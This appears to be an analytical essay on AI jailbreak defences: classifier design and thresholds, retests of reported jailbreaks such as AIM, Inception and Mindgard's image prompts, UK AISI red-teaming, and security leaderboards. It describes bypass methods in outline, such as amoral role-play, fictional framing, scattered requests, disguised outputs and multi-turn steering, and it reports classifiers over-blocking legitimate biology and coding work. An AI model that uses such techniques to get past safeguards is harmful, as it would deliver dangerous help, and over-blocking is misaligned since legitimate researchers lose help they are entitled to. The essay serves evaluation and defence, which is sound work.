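A classifier gives each conversation a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which it blocks. Tightening the threshold means blocking at a lower score. Suppose this raises the catch rate to 99% and the false positive rate to 2%. The third row of the table shows a classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests more accurately.

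| Setting | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked | Harmful share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (95% and 0.5%) | 95 | 5 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Tighter threshold (99% and 2%) | 99 | 1 | about 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Better classifier (95% and 0.05%) | 95 | 5 | about 500 | 16% |

The tighter threshold catches four more harmful conversations and blocks about 15,000 more harmless ones, or about 3,750 for each extra catch. That might be justified if the harmful conversations are about biological weapons, but not if they are about insulting limericks. Most of the 15,000 harmless conversations would probably come from people who work on subjects close to the forbidden one.

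Sharma and colleagues first decided how many false positives they would tolerate, then chose the classifier thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. On real multi-turn conversations, for example, the classifiers could raise the false positive rate by no more than half a percentage point.

### The 2026 redesign

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the first system. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material and have the model reassemble it. They could also get the model to disguise its answer, such as by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The output classifier processed only the answer, so it could not identify the chemicals behind that label.

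In the new system, which Anthropic published in January 2026, an "exchange classifier" checks each answer together with the prompt that produced it. It improved on the old pair of classifiers but needed 50% more computing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore added a first classifier that uses less computing, screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. This first classifier can flag harmless exchanges more often, because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

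They then replaced the lightweight classifier with a probe, a small calculation on the numbers that Claude produces internally while writing an answer. Claude produces those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe and the external classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so their combined score is more reliable than that of two similar classifiers.

| Design | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
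|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, rebuilt | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first (final version) | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In the shadow deployment, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the system would have refused 0.05%, or about 500 conversations in a million. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system needs roughly 1% more computing, compared with 23.7% more for the first version.

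The same post reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design and measured it, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, which would make the fall about a third. The saving in computing is much better established than the fall in refusals.

Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final version over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but one or two more discoveries would have doubled or tripled the rate of serious weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, outside the bounty programme, experts found universal jailbreaks for the version with the lightweight classifier, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

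### The safety margin and the weaker model

Anthropic creates its safety margin by setting the threshold low enough to block requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At the launch, Anthropic described the guardrails as "stricter than would be ideal", and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company expected some legitimate scientific and security work to trigger them. OpenAI similarly warned that Astra's safety checks may interrupt even work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

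The fallback to a weaker model made the wide margin more tolerable, since most people would rather get a weaker answer than a refusal. According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, but a fallback rate of up to one session in twenty is still high for the company's most expensive model.

The help page shows some less obvious drawbacks. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again. The checks cover everything Fable reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block. API customers have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request stops. In some categories, including biology, Anthropic charges even innocent users for requests it blocks before giving any answer. The charge is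 meant to make coordinated attacks on the classifiers more expensive.

A fallback also cannot help much when honest users want the very behaviour that is blocked. Willison quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris on the June 2026 report, in which researchers had asked Fable to fix insecure code. Moussouris argued that the ability "cannot be removed without making the model worse at fixing bugs". The classifier Anthropic then trained flagged more routine coding work, which supports her point.

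### Loosening the biology classifier

Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) noted that users had complained about over-blocking by Claude before Fable 5. Biology was an extreme case, as Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Silicon Canals complained that a model advertised for scientific research could not explain what a prion is without handing the question to a weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the guardrails were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

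Anthropic defended the decision when it announced a looser classifier on August 7, 2026. It said that holding Fable 5 back until the classifier was more precise would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. It also said that biology requests are hard to divide into safe and dangerous ones. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom, and making a live vaccine means growing the germ it protects against.

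For the update, staff described harmless uses in detail in the constitution. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and give doctors more help with clinical work. It still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

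The classifier intervened 85% less often after the change, but that figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests it now misses. Anthropic said it had checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and research-level content, but it gave no miss rate from before or after the change. The company may have improved the classifier, narrowed the safety margin or done both, and these have very different consequences for security. Complaints won't show which it did, because they are likely to come from users who were wrongly blocked, not from people who got dangerous help and have reason to hide it.

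Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity guardrails in September, when it released Fable 5.1, and told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. The company partly explained the reduction by saying that it now allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Some of the reduction therefore came from changing the rules rather than applying them more accurately. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin than usual for the new model because it was better at hacking, and said the model's guardrails were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

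## Do the patches hold?

Patches usually stop the exact prompt reported. They are much less reliable against reworded versions, and skilled testers who keep trying nearly always find a new jailbreak. The evidence comes from a few cases in which someone attacked the same product before and after a patch. In one of them, the original prompts apparently still worked after the patch.

### One jailbreak on two releases

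Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou ran an early test of this kind in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They compared the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They asked each release 100 sensitive questions, first as plain text and then inside AIM, a widely shared jailbreak that told the model to play an amoral character.

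| Model and release | Plain questions answered | Answered with the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 21% | 78% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 5% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 8% | 96% |

GPT-4 improved a lot in three months, but anyone who copied the AIM jailbreak from the internet could still get answers to nearly a third of the questions. GPT-3.5, which ran the free version of ChatGPT, barely changed, so the improvement mainly reached paying users.

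The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed. GPT-4 also answered fewer of the plain questions in June, which suggests OpenAI had made the model more cautious in general. Some of the fall from 78% to 31% may be a side effect of that caution, and OpenAI may never have targeted AIM specifically.

### A jailbreak marked "resolved"

In spring 2025, a jailbreak called Inception worked on chatbots from eight companies, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, with almost the same wording each time. It led the model into a fictional scenario in which the guardrails seemed not to apply. The CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports of security flaws to the companies responsible, made the jailbreak public on April 25 in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). It had alerted the first developers 50 days earlier.

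According to the notice, affected companies had "altered services to prevent the jailbreak", but the list of company responses underneath gives little support for this, and readers could not tell which chatbots had changed or how. Six of the seven listed companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had sent no statement. The seventh, DeepSeek, called Inception a traditional jailbreak and promised to keep improving its guardrails, without mentioning a particular fix. Microsoft is not on the list.

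A security researcher retested the Inception jailbreak in late 2026 and described the result in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. According to a Greek summary of the article, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), the researcher had worked with CERT staff on seven jailbreaks, two of which got past Claude's guardrails. Anthropic marked both of those reports "resolved". In the retest, a few days before the company's stock-market flotation, exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude. The researcher thought even the most basic blocklist would have stopped them.

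If the account is right, this is a worse failure than the June 2023 result for GPT-4, because Anthropic had the prompts and had told the person who found them that the matter was closed. Anthropic may have closed the report without changing anything, or it may have patched the Claude model of the time and lost the patch when it trained a new one. The regression tests that Sharma and colleagues recommended in early 2025 are meant to catch lost patches, and running a handful of saved prompts against each new model takes almost no effort.

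The evidence is one researcher's claim, and that researcher was also complaining that Anthropic did not answer emails. The jailbreak may not have been a high priority, since the CERT Coordination Center rated it as low severity on its own. A company can reasonably leave such a jailbreak alone and work on worse ones, but then "resolved" is the wrong word, because the finder will take it to mean that the prompts no longer work.

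### Mindgard and ChatGPT's images

The British security company Mindgard found in spring 2026 that a slightly altered version of a harmless viral prompt made ChatGPT produce sexualised and very violent images. The prompt did not ask for such content. Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI in May and, according to a BBC article republished by MyJoyOnline, received only an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block.

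OpenAI made a second repair in June, after the BBC contacted it, and said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Mindgard made further small changes to the prompt and still got disturbing images. The BBC understood that OpenAI was continuing to add protections.

OpenAI's statement was about a "type of prompt", which is a broader claim than having blocked one prompt. Mindgard's retest is evidence against that broader claim, but it is compatible with OpenAI having blocked the original prompt, since the researchers had to change the wording to get the images again.

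The same thing had happened a few months before, in February, when Mindgard published a way to make ChatGPT generate nude images and put the faces of public figures on them. According to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard adjusted the prompt and kept generating images. Mindgard later showed the BBC a new image made with the adjusted method.

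Repairs can be broader than this, as Peng and colleagues showed by training a classifier on generated variants. Their experiment used text, and images may be harder because a filter has to distinguish film stills and news photographs of injured people from more harmful images. Still, OpenAI had Mindgard's report for weeks before the BBC contacted the company, long enough to write and test some variants.

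Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it benefits when a fix fails publicly. But the BBC saw some of the images, and OpenAI did not dispute that the prompt had worked.

### Faults in the software around the model

Some reported attacks depend on a flaw in ordinary software as well as on the model's behaviour. Companies seem to fix the software flaws faster than weaknesses in the model itself.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a July 2025 test attack on ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. Staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. They combined these flaws with a prompt injection, which let them take over the computer for that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged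 in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them, though its post does not mention a retest by CAISI.

Researchers retested a 2026 repair, and it held. Developers often encrypt a model's private reasoning before it leaves their servers. The researchers found that all the models in a family shared one encryption key, so they could give a strong model's encrypted reasoning to the weakest model in the family and get it to reveal the text. They reported this to the providers, and Willison quotes the outcome from their paper: "subsequently we were unable to launch the same attacks". This is the clearest success among the published retests by outsiders. The providers could have stopped the attacks by changing how they handled the encrypted text, without making any model better at refusing.

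Two other cases from 2026 concern prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Lockdown Mode is a stricter ChatGPT setting for people worried about such attacks. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported on November 6 that researchers had bypassed it with HTML pop-ups and reached a user's entire chat history, and that OpenAI had patched the flaw. A data leak in Grok reported in June was still open in August.

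These cases are weak evidence of whether a company can stop jailbreaks, because blocking one route by which data leaves a chat, such as a pop-up window, can work even if the model still obeys the injected instruction.

### Repeated testing by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has run the longest series of retests, repeatedly attacking OpenAI's guardrails while the company was repairing them. The retests began in May 2025 with the guardrails against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked the new version. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August.

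In that time, OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product's software, because the institute had found ways to get harmful text in or out without triggering moderation. Others led OpenAI to correct how it enforced its policies or to give its classifiers extra training on particular weaknesses. OpenAI also kept a set of the institute's universal jailbreaks and tested its monitoring system against them as the system improved.

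According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the guardrails were substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak then required sophisticated techniques, and the testers triggered many moderation flags while developing one. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but an ordinary attacker who triggered as many flags would probably be banned before finishing the jailbreak.

The repairs had made the next jailbreak harder but not impossible. A test that records only whether a new technique worked would not show this improvement. The result is also hard to apply to the public product, because the testers could read the private reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and see why an attack had failed.

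#### GPT-5.5: a repair that nobody outside could check

In 2026, UK AISI tested the guardrails meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. It developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the guardrails several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final version because the copy it received had a configuration problem.

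OpenAI disclosed this in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and guardrails. UK AISI gave the same account in its own evaluation, which Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises. The final repair may have worked, but the people who knew the jailbreak best could not confirm this, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

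In the next paragraph of the system card, OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked "all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks" from its external red-teaming campaigns. OpenAI lists those campaigns separately from UK AISI's work, so the result does not confirm that the six-hour jailbreak had stopped working.

#### GPT-5.6: a new jailbreak in every round

UK AISI and OpenAI carried out several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026. OpenAI reports in the system card that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity "in all rounds thus far". The testers often needed only hours, and some of the jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. The model also seemed just as capable under these jailbreaks, whereas some jailbreaks make a model's answers noticeably worse.

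By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that UK AISI reported. The company made a firmer claim about the findings of four private red-teaming organisations, writing that all of these findings "were mitigated before launch". UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

These were the jailbreaks OpenAI most wanted to prevent. It says in the same document that it worries less about narrow jailbreaks in cybersecurity, because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of steps and an attacker who needed a new trick for each one would soon give up. The argument is sensible, but it doesn't apply to a universal jailbreak that keeps working throughout a long task.

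OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks with automated attackers, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. It tested the best universal jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and counted how many the attacker could complete:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
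| Jailbreak, guardrails before the repair | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, guardrails after the repair | 0% |

The first two rows of the table show that the jailbreak did not damage the model's abilities, so the later falls must come from the guardrails. Even before the repair, the guardrails prevented about seven-eighths of what the attacker would otherwise have achieved. The 0%, though, applies to one attack that OpenAI had studied while designing the repair. UK AISI's experts were finding other universal jailbreaks within hours, so a huge automated search evidently missed attacks that a few skilled people would try.

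The institute's testers again had help that criminals lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and immediate feedback on how the classifiers labelled each attempt. This help may explain some of their speed. It also makes the six hours for GPT-5.5 and the "hours" for GPT-5.6 an unreliable measure of whether the guardrails improved between the two models.

Cybersecurity may be harder to guard than biology. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity content. A request to find a flaw in a program can come from its owner or an attacker, and the code is the same in both cases. OpenAI's testing with UK AISI in 2025 concerned biology, which may partly explain its more hopeful outcome.

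The GPT-5.6 system card also shows a guardrail weakening from one model to the next. On a set of severe biology prompts, the model itself avoided unsafe answers 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls this a slight regression. The new model was also much better at answering harmless biology questions that GPT-5.5 had refused. The separate classifiers may have compensated for the drop, but a company that relies on a model's refusals has to measure them again with every release.

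### The cases side by side

| Case | Reported | Repaired | Who retested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM on GPT-4 | Already public | By June 2023, perhaps not deliberately | Chen, Zaharia and Zou | Original worked less often (78% to 31%) |
| Inception on Claude | March 2025 | Marked "resolved", date unknown | A researcher who had reported it, late 2026 | Original still worked |
| OpenAI's biology guardrails | From May 2025 | Continually until August 2025 | UK AISI | New techniques became harder to find |
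| ChatGPT Agent takeover | July 2025 | Within one business day | No known retest | Unknown |
| ChatGPT nude images | February 2026 | Date unknown | Mindgard | Small variation worked |
| ChatGPT violent images | May 2026 | June 2026, after a press enquiry | Mindgard | Small variation worked |
| Encrypted reasoning | 2026 | By August 2026 | The researchers who found it | Original failed |
| Grok data leak (prompt injection) | June 2026 | Not by August 2026 | Not applicable | Still open |
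| Lockdown Mode (prompt injection) | By November 2026 | By November 6, 2026 | No known retest | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 cyber jailbreak | Before launch, 2026 | Before launch | UK AISI tried | Could not verify |
| GPT-5.6 cyber jailbreaks | Each round, 2026 | OpenAI "worked to" mitigate each one | UK AISI | New technique worked every time |
| GPT-5.6 automated attack | Found by OpenAI | Before launch | OpenAI | Original failed (10% to 0%) |

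Most retesters ran only one kind of test. Mindgard looked for variations, and UK AISI looked for new universal jailbreaks. The researchers behind the encrypted-reasoning attack reported that the same attacks had stopped working, which leaves open whether a modified one would succeed. The patches listed as successes in the table therefore mostly passed the easiest test, a repeat of the original attack, and can't fairly be compared directly with the failures.

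### How much can a retest prove?

One success is enough to disprove a claim that a jailbreak no longer works. Showing that it has stopped working takes far more attempts, because a model's answers vary. Suppose a tester tries an old jailbreak ten times after a patch and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent, the technique could still have a success rate of up to about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level:

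1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A tester would need to see a jailbreak fail about 300 times in a row to conclude, with 95% confidence, that it works less than 1% of the time. Spokespeople who announce that a jailbreak is fixed rarely say how many times anyone tested it.

Small samples can also make a guardrail appear to improve. Malwarebytes cites two rounds of tests by reporters who asked Grok for sexualised images. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second, five days later. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Even if the guardrail did improve, the problem was far from fixed, because Grok still complied with two-thirds of the requests.

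Outsiders also seldom know what a company changed, so they can misread a failed jailbreak. The company might have patched the technique, replaced the model for unrelated reasons, or changed how it treats the tester. OpenAI can move an account with suspicious activity onto stricter blocking, and someone who retries jailbreaks for a week is the kind of user it would flag. A researcher could then report that a patch works even though the same prompt still succeeds from a new account.

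Companies know what they changed, but their own comparisons can overstate the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Those earlier models are almost bound to do badly on it, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the gap between them and Astra probably exaggerates the improvement. To check that Astra had not just learned the style of its training attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training.

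OpenAI's other jailbreak test for Astra is closer to what UK AISI does. The attackers adjust their approach over several turns, and Astra passes only if it withstands every attempt within a set budget. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. Both tests used the model without the classifiers that protect the public product.

Published cases also overrepresent patches that failed. Journalists are more likely to report that a jailbreak has returned after a company said it was fixed than that an old prompt is now refused, and researchers tend to move on once an attack stops working. The encrypted-reasoning repair became public because the researchers mentioned it in their paper. For each case like Mindgard's, there may be many successful patches that nobody wrote about. System cards have the opposite bias because the company chooses what to include, which makes OpenAI's admission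 about UK AISI's repeated success more credible.

Testing every jailbreak in a large collection on each new release would give a better picture. *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, by 0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty for AI models, comes fairly close to this. 0DIN's count of working bypasses fell from 130 to 91 to 11 over successive Claude releases, and the company credits Anthropic with blocking more of the old techniques each time. However, the newest model had been out for much less time than the others when 0DIN counted, and all 11 of its bypasses were found on its first day.

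## How far do claimed guardrails differ from measured robustness?

Three groups tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 and got very different results. FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks and found no universal jailbreak. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing. In OpenAI's own test, the model failed to refuse 41% of the jailbreak prompts. These results can all be correct because the testers used different attackers, tested different parts of the product and counted success differently.

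The same differences explain most of the gap between what companies claim and what outsiders measure. Anthropic's and OpenAI's main claims are largely consistent with the outside evidence, but those claims cover less than a casual reader would think.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI claim

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Three days later, in its statement on the government order, Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the guardrails without finding one. It added that these tests showed the guardrails to be "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model".

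Anthropic also said that every guardrail in the industry was vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 eventually. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks, an especially dangerous kind, "very expensive to produce". Because the claim is about how hard universal jailbreaks are to find, the 11 working bypasses that 0DIN counted on the model's first day don't contradict it.

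OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra had a 91.5% refusal rate in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra more loosely as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks". The refusal rate is more informative, though OpenAI designed the test.

Neither company's result automatically applies to the models that followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2 has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards", but "strong" is too vague to compare with a test result. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra behaved quite differently from GPT-6 Astra in an outside test of biology requests.

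### The cost of finding a jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard is the most useful outside comparison because it tests four companies' models with the same attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote the techniques instead of copying them because they expected companies to have patched the exact prompts that circulate widely.

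Software then combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand. The researchers tested these on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. To save money, they first tried each attack on a few requests per domain and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half. An attack counted as universal if it eventually succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's 72 requests.

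| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The costs for Grok and Gemini are estimates of what an attacker with FAR.AI's software would spend before finding a universal jailbreak. For the other two models, the researchers had no successes to average, so they calculated a statistical lower limit on the cost. The real cost could be far higher, or these combinations might include no universal jailbreak.

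These results support Anthropic's claim that universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 are hard to find. They don't show that finding one is "very expensive", because a criminal group could easily afford $14,000. They also don't confirm that Fable 5's guardrails are much better than those of earlier models, because Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored zero too. The attacks were too weak to separate the newer models from the older ones. 0DIN's falling count of working bypasses fits Anthropic's claim better.

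Newer models aren't always harder to jailbreak. The expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, so xAI seems to have strengthened its safeguards in that domain. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more.

FAR.AI's publicity slightly overstates its own result. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and the expert attacks produced no universal biology jailbreak for that model. The low cost, which was $24 for cybersecurity alone, is still a serious problem for xAI.

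The tests may also have missed some jailbreaks. Three automated graders scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but had missed 23.6% of the real successes. Suppose a jailbreak truly works on 90% of requests and the graders miss successes at that rate:

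0.90 × (1 − 0.236) ≈ 0.69

The jailbreak would appear to work on 69% of requests and would not count as universal. Timm and colleagues accept that there may be more jailbreaks than they reported, but argue that this does not change the ranking of the models. That seems right, since the same graders found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini.

### Three more outside tests

In their Canadian audit, Steel and colleagues tested ten harmful outputs from six categories in a proposed online safety law, including cyberbullying of children, encouraging child self-harm, inciting violence and spreading hatred. They used an attacking model to try to elicit each output over several turns, with up to three attempts each in English and French. That gave about 60 attacks for each app or API.

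Only 5% of attacks on Meta AI's app succeeded, because a classifier blocked most of them before the model could answer. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 62% of the time through its API and 67% through its app, so any extra guardrails in the app had little visible effect. For one Gemini model, 77% of attacks succeeded in English and 47% in French. A company that reports only English results could easily miss a difference like this, whether the model is more or less robust in other languages.

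The audit ran only 60 attacks per product, so small differences could be due to chance. The 2% rate for Claude's Haiku model reflects one successful attack, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. The audit therefore can't establish whether Haiku or Meta AI is harder to jailbreak, though chance can't explain the gap between either of them and Gemini. Haiku's good result also doesn't test Anthropic's main claim, because Haiku is a smaller model than Fable 5 and the audit did not cover cybersecurity.

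Cisco, which sells network and security products, tested chatbots with requests about biological weapons. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's researchers got past the guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering each conversation towards the forbidden subject. Attack success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted every attack.

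The 88% is a maximum, so it doesn't describe a typical model or the best-protected one. "Information about biological weapons" can also mean anything from history to laboratory instructions. Still, the result is a reason not to treat FAR.AI's zeros as proof that nobody can get such information. FAR.AI was looking for universal jailbreaks, whereas Cisco's researchers could succeed in one conversation with a technique that didn't have to work in others.

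Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. Guardrails can apparently be too strict for disease researchers and still fail against an attacker who works up to a harmful request over five turns.

MLCommons, an industry group that develops tests for AI systems, measured how much jailbreaks weaken a model's guardrails. According to *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, testers score a model on a standard set of harmful requests, then score it again after adding jailbreaks, using the same automated evaluator both times. MLCommons calls the difference between the scores the "Resilience Gap". A model that answered safely 90% of the time without jailbreaks and 70% with them would have a gap of 20 percentage points.

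In the draft benchmark, the average score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 of them received a lower safety grade. Five models that accept images as well as text lost 25.27 points on average. MLCommons says that none of the 39 models had a jailbreak score equal to its ordinary safety rating. A company that publishes only its model's score on plain harmful requests is therefore likely to make the guardrails look stronger than they are against someone trying to get past them.

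The size of the gap can mislead too. A model that responds safely 50% of the time without jailbreaks and 48% with them has a gap of two points. One that falls from 95% to 80% has a gap of 15 points but is much safer in both tests, so readers need both scores as well as the difference.

The MLCommons draft used only public, widely known attacks, which developers have had the most opportunity to patch. Its results are therefore good evidence that the weakness is common. They don't help anyone check a particular company's claim, because MLCommons left a public leaderboard naming the systems tested to the full version.

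### The subject of the request

Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest results are in cybersecurity and biological or chemical weapons. Developers have concentrated on these areas because misuse there could do the most damage. FAR.AI reasons that a model with weak guardrails in these areas is probably weak elsewhere too. Strong guardrails in these areas don't imply strong ones elsewhere, since a company may have trained excellent classifiers for biology and none for harassment.

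Xander Davies, who leads jailbreak testing at UK AISI, said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk to other researchers, that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. This difference within the same model explains how a developer can report strong guardrails in a system card while people on social media post shocking answers within hours of the launch.

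Developers can also design guardrails to cover only some of the harms within a domain. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back online, it published a detailed list of the cybersecurity harms its classifiers are and aren't designed to prevent. If a tester gets the model to help with a harm the classifiers aren't designed to prevent, that doesn't show that the classifiers failed. Users who have read only that the model has "strong safeguards" could reasonably expect the classifiers to block both kinds of harm.

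Davies also described progress. His team took about ten minutes to break one model and just over seven hours to break another released six months later. But the ten-minute attack was a public one the team already knew, so the comparison is partly between reusing a jailbreak and inventing one. If someone published the seven-hour jailbreak, the next attacker could probably use it in minutes.

Davies attributes most of the progress to companies' spending on classifiers and special training, because more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak in a public competition that his team helped run. This fits the results for Grok 4.5 and for Gemini, where the Canadian audit found no improvement in a newer release. He also said that his team had broken every model it had tried, and that attackers had developed better methods each time the defences improved.

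### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

FAR.AI decided on all of its attacks in advance. Some included a follow-up message, but it was the same whatever the model had answered. The researchers left out methods that use each response to search for a better prompt. These can be much more effective against well-guarded models, but running them for every model and hundreds of requests would have cost too much.

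*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, adapted to a particular defence, can get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Steel and colleagues cite a 2025 example in which Rahman and colleagues used adaptive conversations to jailbreak a model that people had thought nearly immune to single-message attacks, with a 96% success rate. FAR.AI's finding of zero successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol does not conflict with UK AISI's repeated success, because the institute's experts could change their approach after every refusal.

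Fixed tests are still valuable because every model faces the same attacks and another laboratory can repeat the comparison. FAR.AI fairly calls its test a minimum standard. A model that fails is vulnerable to known techniques that competitors have blocked, but passing is much weaker evidence that a model would resist a skilled attacker with a week to try.

The results of adaptive tests depend on the attackers' skill, time and knowledge of the system, so five hours of work by one team may not be equivalent to five hours by another. Davies himself called attack time a "pretty rough metric". This measure works best when the same team attacks several models, though the team may have learned something from the earlier ones.

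GPT-6 Astra beat earlier OpenAI models on both a fixed test and an adaptive one, and OpenAI says the adaptive attackers were quite different from the ones it had used in training. This is better evidence of general improvement than a high score on prompts that resemble the training examples. But the attackers came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, so outsiders might still find attacks that it didn't.

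### The model without its classifiers

A company's published figures can also understate its product's robustness. If OpenAI measured the 91.5% without classifiers, as it did the jailbreak results in Astra's system card, the classifiers would stop some of the remaining 8.5% from reaching users. FAR.AI tested models through the companies' APIs, with any additional guardrails the companies had switched on there.

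*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of several configurations of the model before its release on November 17. With the biology classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, though earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests more reliably. Versions with the full set of guardrails consistently refused them.

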